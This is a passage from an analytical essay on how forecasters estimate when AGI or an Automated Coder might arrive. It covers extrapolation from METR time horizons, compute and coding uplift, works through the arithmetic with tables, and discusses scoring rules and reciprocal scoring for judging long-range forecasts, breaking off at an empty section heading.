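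Thelot concludes from the similarities that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight, and that the warnings are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's illustrations of the pattern is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. A real asteroid warning would come from a small group who saw the asteroid first and demanded urgent action, and the right response would be to check the orbit.

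A better argument from resemblance relies on the record of past predictions. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse, all wrong so far. After 200 failures and no successes, a common rule of thumb gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being right. If a forecast of AI catastrophe were just the next item on the list, we could nearly ignore it. But most of the predictions on the list are religious, and the dispute is about whether a forecast based on computing trends belongs with them. The list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. If the forecast is of a new era rather than the end of the world, we should also compare it with agriculture and industry, which did transform society.

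The largest difference between the two kinds of belief is measurement. Martin's followers had no measurements showing that the water was rising, while AI forecasters can point to tests, such as METR's time horizons, on which each generation of models does better than the last. These results are strong evidence that AI will soon do more of the work that programmers do. They are much weaker evidence for a transformed society, which also depends on how people and companies respond, and they provide almost no evidence about immortality.

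Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the "white hot" excitement about AGI makes him suspicious. Excitement is a fair reason to check a claim, but not to reject it. His complaint that definitions of AGI are "all over the map" is stronger.

### Telling a forecast from a faith

A forecaster should be able to say in advance what would prove the forecast wrong. Martin did this better than many people who expect AGI, since she named the day and the disaster. Her example shows that a prediction can be easy to refute and still have no good evidence for it. Some AI forecasts can also be refuted, such as the range Ajeya Cotra published for what METR's longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026. "AGI is coming soon" is too vague to refute. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI can be decisively tested only by building it,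 so it is refutable in principle but not in a useful way.

Published revisions are another good sign, but only if they respond to evidence. Jensen revised his date many times, but a prophet whose date has passed can only choose a later one. Forecasters canrevise a date in either direction before it arrives and explain why. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has moved its dates both later and earlier. Cotra titled the post that discussed her forecast *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an admission that prophets do not usually make. Company leaders' remarks to journalists and the timelines people mention to friends come with no such record of revisions.

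Forecasters should also lose something when they are wrong. Tournaments, bets and LEAP's accuracy prizes do this for short-term questions, but almost nothing does it for forecasts of AGI itself.

This kind of penalty differs from sacrifice. Laughead lost his job for promoting Martin's prophecy, and on the night it failed he told Riecken that he had cut every bridge and "can't afford to doubt". His losses had made it harder for him to admit the mistake, whereas a scoring rule penalizes people for continuing to be wrong. People who have changed careers because they expect AGI soon are under some of the same pressure. Someone who has published a probability of 40%, and can lower it to 30% without embarrassment, can resist that pressure more easily than someone who has told everyone they know that the world is about to end.

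## How do forecasters work out a date?

To put a probability on AGI arriving by a certain year, most forecasters now pick something they can measure, estimate how fast it is growing and decide what level it must reach. The date then follows by simple arithmetic, so they argue mainly about the inputs. An older method ignores AI's progress and considers only how long people have been trying to build AGI.

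### Counting the years of failure

Researchers have pursued human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by 2026 they had not reached it after about 70 years. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy worked out what someone who knew little more than that should expect. His method starts with a guess, p, at the chance of success in the first year. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 1/p).

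Davidson's central guess was p = 1/300. With n = 70, the formula gives 1/370, or about 0.27% a year, which adds up to about 2.6% over the next ten years. The 1 in 202 chance that the next prediction of the apocalypse comes true is from the same formula, with n = 200 and p = 1/2.

The initial guess affects the estimate far more than the history does, because 70 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson thought initial guesses from 1/1000 to 1/100 were reasonable, and these give a yearly chance today of 0.09% to 0.59%.

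The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year is one attempt, 2027 is no more promising than 1957, when hardly anyone worked on AI. If we count effort instead, and the field puts as much labour and computing into the next five years as it did into the previous 70, the chance of success in those five years is about 16%, compared with 1.3% when we count calendar years. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who has never seen an AI system, but few forecasters would now rely on it alone.

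### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody had trained such a model, so she based her estimates on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She then projected how quickly algorithms would become more efficient, chips would become cheaper and spending would rise.

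The calculation can be simplified with round numbers. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, its main model of 2020. If the requirement is 10^33 operations, developers need about three billion times as much computing, which is almost 32 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar each double every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, developers gain 1.3 doublings a year. They would then reach the requirement in about 24 years, in 2044. Cotra's full version combined several requirements, limited how far spending could rise, and gave a median of about 2050.

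Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, for several reasons. With hindsight, her most damaging assumption was probably that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had doubled about every eight months. In the simplified version, using that faster rate alone moves the date from 2044 to 2033.

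The biological estimates are a weaker basis for a date than the trends. Each tenfold change in the requirement moves the simplified date by about two and a half years, and Cotra's lowest and highest estimates are 17 tenfold steps apart. No known law connects the computation in a brain, let alone in evolution, with what a machine needs. But the AI Futures Project still uses her idea of combining computing power and better algorithms in one quantity, which forecasters call effective compute.

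### Extending the time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters a direct measure of what AI can do, METR's time horizon, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon, counts the doublings needed to reach it from the present one, and multiplies that number by the doubling time.

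Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, estimates when AI will be able to do one-month tasks 80% of the time. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can do at that success rate doubles every 170 days. At that pace, AI reaches one-month tasks in four years. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, or a nearly 390-fold increase, so the calculation must have started from tasks of about 26 minutes. The post expresses little confidence in the result, because growth in computing will probably slow towards the end of those four years and AI may have begun to speed up its own development by then.

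More recent figures give much earlier dates. If the 50% horizon is now a 40-hour week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in about 7 months, a working year in 20 months and ten working years in 32 months. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take 40 months to reach a working year.

Nobody knows which of those targets is right. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list this among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, whereas a company's engineers also have to decide what is worth building. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. His reaction may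 have been sound, but he based it on an impression of one model rather than a measurement. At a doubling time of four months, the cut brings the date forward by about six months.

The choice of period also matters. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow. Much of the increase came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Laboratories could raise their spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep raising its share forever. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow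 to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Errors in the present horizon usually affect the date less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

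The problem gets worse when a model can complete nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR has since added longer tasks.

Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal work. At 80% success, he puts the METR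 horizon at 33 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay the date by about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Naam also reports that the gap is growing, which means the horizon on real work is doubling more slowly, so the delay would be longer. Some of the gap may come from his method, because he inferred the METR horizons from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks. But he is right that a forecast of when companies can do without their engineers should give a lot of weight to how well AI does their work.

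### Growth that speeds up

The method becomes much more fragile if the doublings get faster. The best-known forecast to allow for this is the one behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding and then rapidly improves itself during 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but many readers didn't notice that the team's medians were somewhat later, which means the forecast put most of the probability after 2027.

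The model behind the scenario gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24 and so on. The total stays below 40 months however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

In June 2025 titotal, who later criticised LEAP's scenario question, published a long critique of the model. One of titotal's main objections was that this curve largely determines the answer regardless of the data. If AI can do one-hour tasks today and needs to do 2,000-hour tasks, the wait is 44 months with steady four-month doublings and 27 months on the accelerating curve. If AI can do only one-second tasks today, the wait rises by 47 months to 91 with steady doublings, but by only 9 months to 36 on the accelerating curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted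 METR's past measurements badly and that the team had not justified it well enough to support such precise dates.

Two arguments support expecting some acceleration. People can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at everything could do tasks of any length. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling. Long tasks may also need few skills that shorter ones don't, which would make later doublings easier. But we can't tell from either argument when the acceleration starts, and the choice of 10% was a guess.

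The evidence that each doubling of task length is easier for AI than the last is mixed at best. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rises by roughly the same amount each time the human time doubles. AI that was improving steadily would therefore seem to speed up as it moved through the 2 to 30 minute range. Doublings don't generally get easier for longer tasks, at least at the lengths in Fithian's data.

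Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that there is no scale on which each step is an equal improvement in AI, as each degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature. Without such a scale, we cannot say that AI itself is improving exponentially. A trend in task length therefore cannot show that intelligence is accelerating, though it can still help predict task length.

One of the model's authors apologised for updating it without an announcement and called criticism helpful. He conceded that its medians were by then 2029 and 2030, but said it still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The team also maintained that the forecast was, unfortunately, the best in the world, and challenged others to produce a better one. That is a fair challenge, but the best available model can still be too weak to improve on an honest guess, and readers are more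 likely to recognise how uncertain a guess is.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) improved on the team's earlier model. It put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model tracks effective compute and uses the time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. However, the team still had to use judgment to choose the target horizon and decide how much AI would speed up research.

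The team also uses the scenario as a timetable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, it put coding automation about 21 months away. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves coding automation to the end of 2027. This assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and that the pace stays the same, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

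### A worked date

In August 2026 Lifland and his colleagues introduced a method they prefer to the time horizon. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast as they would without AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method treats the uplift minus 1 as the part due to AI and assumes that this part doubles every d months.

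After t months it will be (present − 1) × 2^(t/d). The target date comes when this equals (target − 1), so the wait is

d × log2[(target − 1)/(present − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part due to AI, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That requires log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

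Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
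| Target uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target affects the date least, which is the method's main advantage over the time horizon. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full AI Futures Model's median-case figure, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. The present uplift matters a lot if it is close to 1, because the amount above 1 is then very small and takes many doublings to become large.

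### How much faster do programmers work with AI?

The method therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well. The best evidence should come from experiments in which researchers randomly choose the tasks on which a programmer may use AI. In METR's first such experiment, from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Dubach (2026) points out that they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

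METR began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* quotes the finding that AI cut the time taken by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Those cuts correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

These figures are probably too low. METR (2026) explained that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these were presumably some of those it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and had trouble measuring how long some developers spent working. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If 1.04 were the true figure, his other inputs would give a wait of about 44 months, until 2030.

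Surveys give much higher figures. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after also considering a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift at 1.7 for all AI research work, including tasks other than coding.

Staff may overstate the uplift, since METR's first experiment shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Staff may remember the tasks AI did very well and forget the time they spent fixing its mistakes. They may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. Those at AI companies are also tempted to believe that their product works.

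They may also be thinking only of writing code, which Dubach puts at 25–35% of software development work. If coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times faster. An uplift of 20 corresponds to an Automated Coder only if it applies to everything software engineers do.

The estimated doubling time relies on the same surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part due to AI rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings of just under two months each. Staff reported the 4 while using Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was longer.

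Lifland and his colleagues argue that staff exaggeration would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been getting significantly worse. This is correct if staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, but they may well have exaggerated more as enthusiasm for coding agents grew. If the first figure was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2, there were only two doublings, each taking about six months after the same correction for Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo's date would then move to late 2028.

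### When several methods agree

The team also forecasts from revenue. They estimate how an AI company's revenue rises with its models' ability, and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing a company uses to serve customers. A company could earn a great deal from AI that still needed human programmers.

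With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods all gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, since he says he did not calculate the dates in advance. However, he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow. If it grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early. The team also admits that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

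By November the team had a new kind of evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 is 1.74). They now focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

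One of their methods used the existing model, which simulates many futures with different inputs. They kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and half of those had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model is right. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, so much acceleration had less than a 4% chance, so the filter discarded nearly all the futures and kept the most extreme ones. Seeing something that unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. The team looked for mistakes in it but reached no firm conclusions, so I don't consider February 2027 better supported than the later dates.

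The 1.7 estimate is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

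### From a model's answer to a belief

A model's probabilities cover only the possibilities its authors thought of. Forecasters therefore adjust them to reach an all-things-considered view, which also allows for mistakes in the model and for other people's opinions.

In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. These lower figures would follow if he gave the model an 80% chance of being roughly right and, in case it was wrong, put the chances at 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The average for 2030 is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%, and the same calculation for 2035 gives about 80%. He did not describe his adjustment this way, but putting numbers on a vague doubt makes it easier to examine.

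Lifland also moved his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than his model's and moved the date one month earlier. His final median was six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, which leaves out AI's help with further AI research.

Their all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder in August were:

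| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon it could happen, but Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by 40 years on how late it could happen. Doubt about a model usually pushes the late end of a forecast later, because an unforeseen obstacle could delay AI for decades, while a milestone expected next year can't come much sooner.

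These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before August, the team's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, even though some of the authors were explicitly assuming there would be none.

To get an ordinary forecast, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody intervenes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development substantially, and that this would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by then to 20%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Halstead could then think an Automated Coder is likely by 2030 without intervention, but slightly less likely than not overall.

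## How can confidence be tested when the event is years away?

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and anyone will be able to score that forecast in 2030. Lifland's forecast runs to 2070, and most people who read it today will want to know whether to trust it long before then. Scoring rules work well once the outcome is known, but the substitutes people use while they wait work less well, and each can mislead in a different way.

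### Two scoring rules

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. Some papers, including *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), double the result, so scores from different sources may need converting. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and lower is again better.

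Under both rules, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her real belief. If she believes that an event has probability q but reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. A penalty equal to the unsquared size of the error could encourage her to report false certainty. Someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%.

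The two rules treat a surprise differently. Here are the scores for forecasts of 2% and 9%:

| | 2% forecast | 9% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both forecasters score badly if the event happens, but the one who said 9% gave it 4.5 times as much probability as the one who said 2%, and the difference between their logarithmic scores depends on that ratio. The 9% forecaster scores slightly worse each time a similar event fails to happen, and it takes about 20 such failures to cancel the advantage from one event that does happen.

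The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. If one happens, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00) but very different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 9.2). The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who disagree about small risks. However, it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens, and good forecasts later can't offset it.

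### Calibration and discrimination

A good average Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which forecasting researchers call discrimination. Imagine 200 events, of which 60 happen. Anna gives each a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, and her score is 0.21. Ben gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.09 because he can discriminate. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but gives them 100% and 0%. She discriminates as well as he does, but she scores 0.10 because she is overconfident.

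Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive, so a score means little until we compare it with other people's scores on the same questions.

### How many questions it takes

One event can't settle whether someone is calibrated, and even a large error takes many questions to detect. Consider a forecaster who gives 10% to a long series of events that really happen 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, we need about

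[(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1]² ≈ 85 questions.

Of 85 events, we would expect 8 or 9 to happen if the forecaster is right and 17 if the true rate is 20%.

This assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI aren't. A single better training method could determine whether AI passes a mathematics test, a coding test and a law exam. If the answers to any two of n questions have a correlation of r, the n questions carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 85 questions carry only as much information as about 9 independent ones, and no number of questions carries more than 10 would. A forecaster could answer a thousand questions about AI in 2027 without showing whether the events he called 10% likely were really 20% likely. Spreading the questions over many years would help, because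 different years bring different surprises, but it would take years to get the results.

### Near-term questions

The obvious substitute is to find out who is best at forecasting questions that resolve soon, and trust those people on the distant ones. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, identified superforecasters this way. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most of the tournament's forecasts were for one to six months ahead.

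Forecasting usually gets easier as the date approaches and information improves. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, analysed 414,168 scores from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They object that the usual way of averaging Brier scores lets people improve their scores by waiting to forecast. They would give more weight to late errors, because these are less excusable and someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at the start. This makes sense for finding people who respond well to news, but the forecasts we need to judge about AGI in 2045 are all early ones.

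Near-term questions also can't separate people who disagree only about what happens later. If two forecasters both expect METR's time horizon to keep doubling through 2028, but only one expects it to stall after that, they will get the same scores until then. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, people's short-range accuracy was not correlated with their beliefs about long-range risk, so deferring to the best short-range forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about long-range risk.

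### Conditional questions

A forecaster can also predict what will follow if something checkable happens first, as LEAP's panelists did when they estimated the risk of catastrophe for different levels of AI capability in 2030. But such a forecast can be tested only if its condition is met, so a forecast whose condition has a 10% chance of being met will go untested 90% of the time.

Readers may also mistake a pair of conditional forecasts for a claim about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a government order to wear masks during an epidemic. Suppose that a severe epidemic with 400,000 deaths and a mild one with 200,000 are equally likely, and that a mask order would cut deaths by 10% in either. Governments are more likely to order masks in a severe epidemic, so the chance of an order is 80% in the severe epidemic and 20% in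 the mild one. The correct forecast is then 324,000 deaths if there is an order and 240,000 if there isn't. Anyone who took the difference to be the effect of the order would wrongly conclude that it causes 84,000 deaths, although it reduces deaths in both epidemics.

Questions about AI policy have the same problem. Governments may be more likely to license AI models after a frightening accident, so a good forecaster could expect more harm in worlds with licensing even while believing that licensing reduces harm. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. Policymakers care about this question, but nobody can fully score the answer, because it compares a world with the policy to one without it, and only one of them will exist.

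### Scoring people on what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues therefore proposed reciprocal scoring, which can score forecasts before the outcome is known. They divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best way to predict its median is to try to be accurate too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning the answer people settle on when they have to match each other without talking.

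Forecasters can also match each other without doing the work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. A forecaster who does no work answers 0, one who does a quick search answers 100 million, and one who models the question carefully answers 500 million. If all three answer 0, none can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true of 100 million. The careful answer is the only stable one if the others know that at least one forecaster will do the work regardless, and if everyone who does the work expects the rest to reach the same result. The second condition is hard to meet for AGI, because well-informed people still disagree widely after studying the same data.

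The best test of the method so far used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly offered them prizes for being close to the true result, prizes for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lottery. Median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

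This is good evidence that rewarding people for matching a skilled panel can motivate them about as well as rewarding them for being right. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes for accuracy about 30 June, so the exercise still depended on the actual outcome. A panel forecasting the year 2100 would not have that incentive.

Karger and colleagues' second study came closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of this ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but gave less support to the high ranking of a stay-at-home order.

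The teams agreed with each other, but their median forecasts were too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the toll had nearly reached 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same models and news stories, so they could easily make the same mistakes, and scoring them against each other would not have exposed those mistakes.

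A more serious danger is that the method rewards conformity. A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and expects the other group's median to be 10%, should answer 10% if she wants only the prize. If she cares equally about the prize and the truth, and her regret grows with the square of each error, she should answer 20%. After the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The gap between report and belief averaged about 15%.

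Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect each other to be biased. They add that large teams will find most obscure information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of coming across an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This addresses the problem of overlooked facts, but it doesn't help someone whose argument everybody has read and most reject, which is a common position in disputes about AI.

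Organisers can reduce the temptation by collecting ordinary forecasts and afterwards rating people by how close they were to the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared five kinds of evidence about who forecasts well and ranked agreement with other forecasters roughly second, behind actual accuracy and ahead of behaviour, psychological tests and subject expertise. This measure works because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. If the crowd is wrong about AGI, the people who most closely share its error will get the best ratings.

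Supporters of these methods don't promise that they will work for distant events. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk, and argue that it would be worthwhile even if the gains were limited to the next one to five years.

### Old long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser reviewed decades-old forecasts for Open Philanthropy to learn how well people predict events decades away, but found that he could learn little from them. Many are too vague to judge, including one from 1964 that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Most lacked probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few could be compared with a simple rival forecast, such as an extension of the existing trend, to show how hard the question had been.

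In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists for the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer time horizons on topics where expertise had not helped even over shorter ones.

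The specialists' advantage depended partly on which events happened to occur. Their lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule, since few people in the 1990s expected to find any skill in forecasts 25 years ahead.

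The results are evidence against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless. They are less encouraging about AGI, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. A forecaster in 1997 could compare Pakistan with Ireland and look up which countries had already built nuclear weapons. AGI forecasters have no earlier cases to consult, and AI is changing fast.

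Tetlock and colleagues also discuss checking whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent with each other, which can be done without waiting for the event. If an event has a 1% chance each year, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Averaging the yearly chances would wrongly give 1%, and adding them would wrongly give 100%. Similarly, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in the next five years should give it 41% over 25 years if the yearly chance stays the same. If she says 15%, she implies a chance of less than 6% over the 20 years after the first five, and she should have a reason for expecting the yearly chance to fall that much. Forecasts that fail this test need fixing, though passing it doesn't rule out their being badly wrong.

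### AI systems as forecasters

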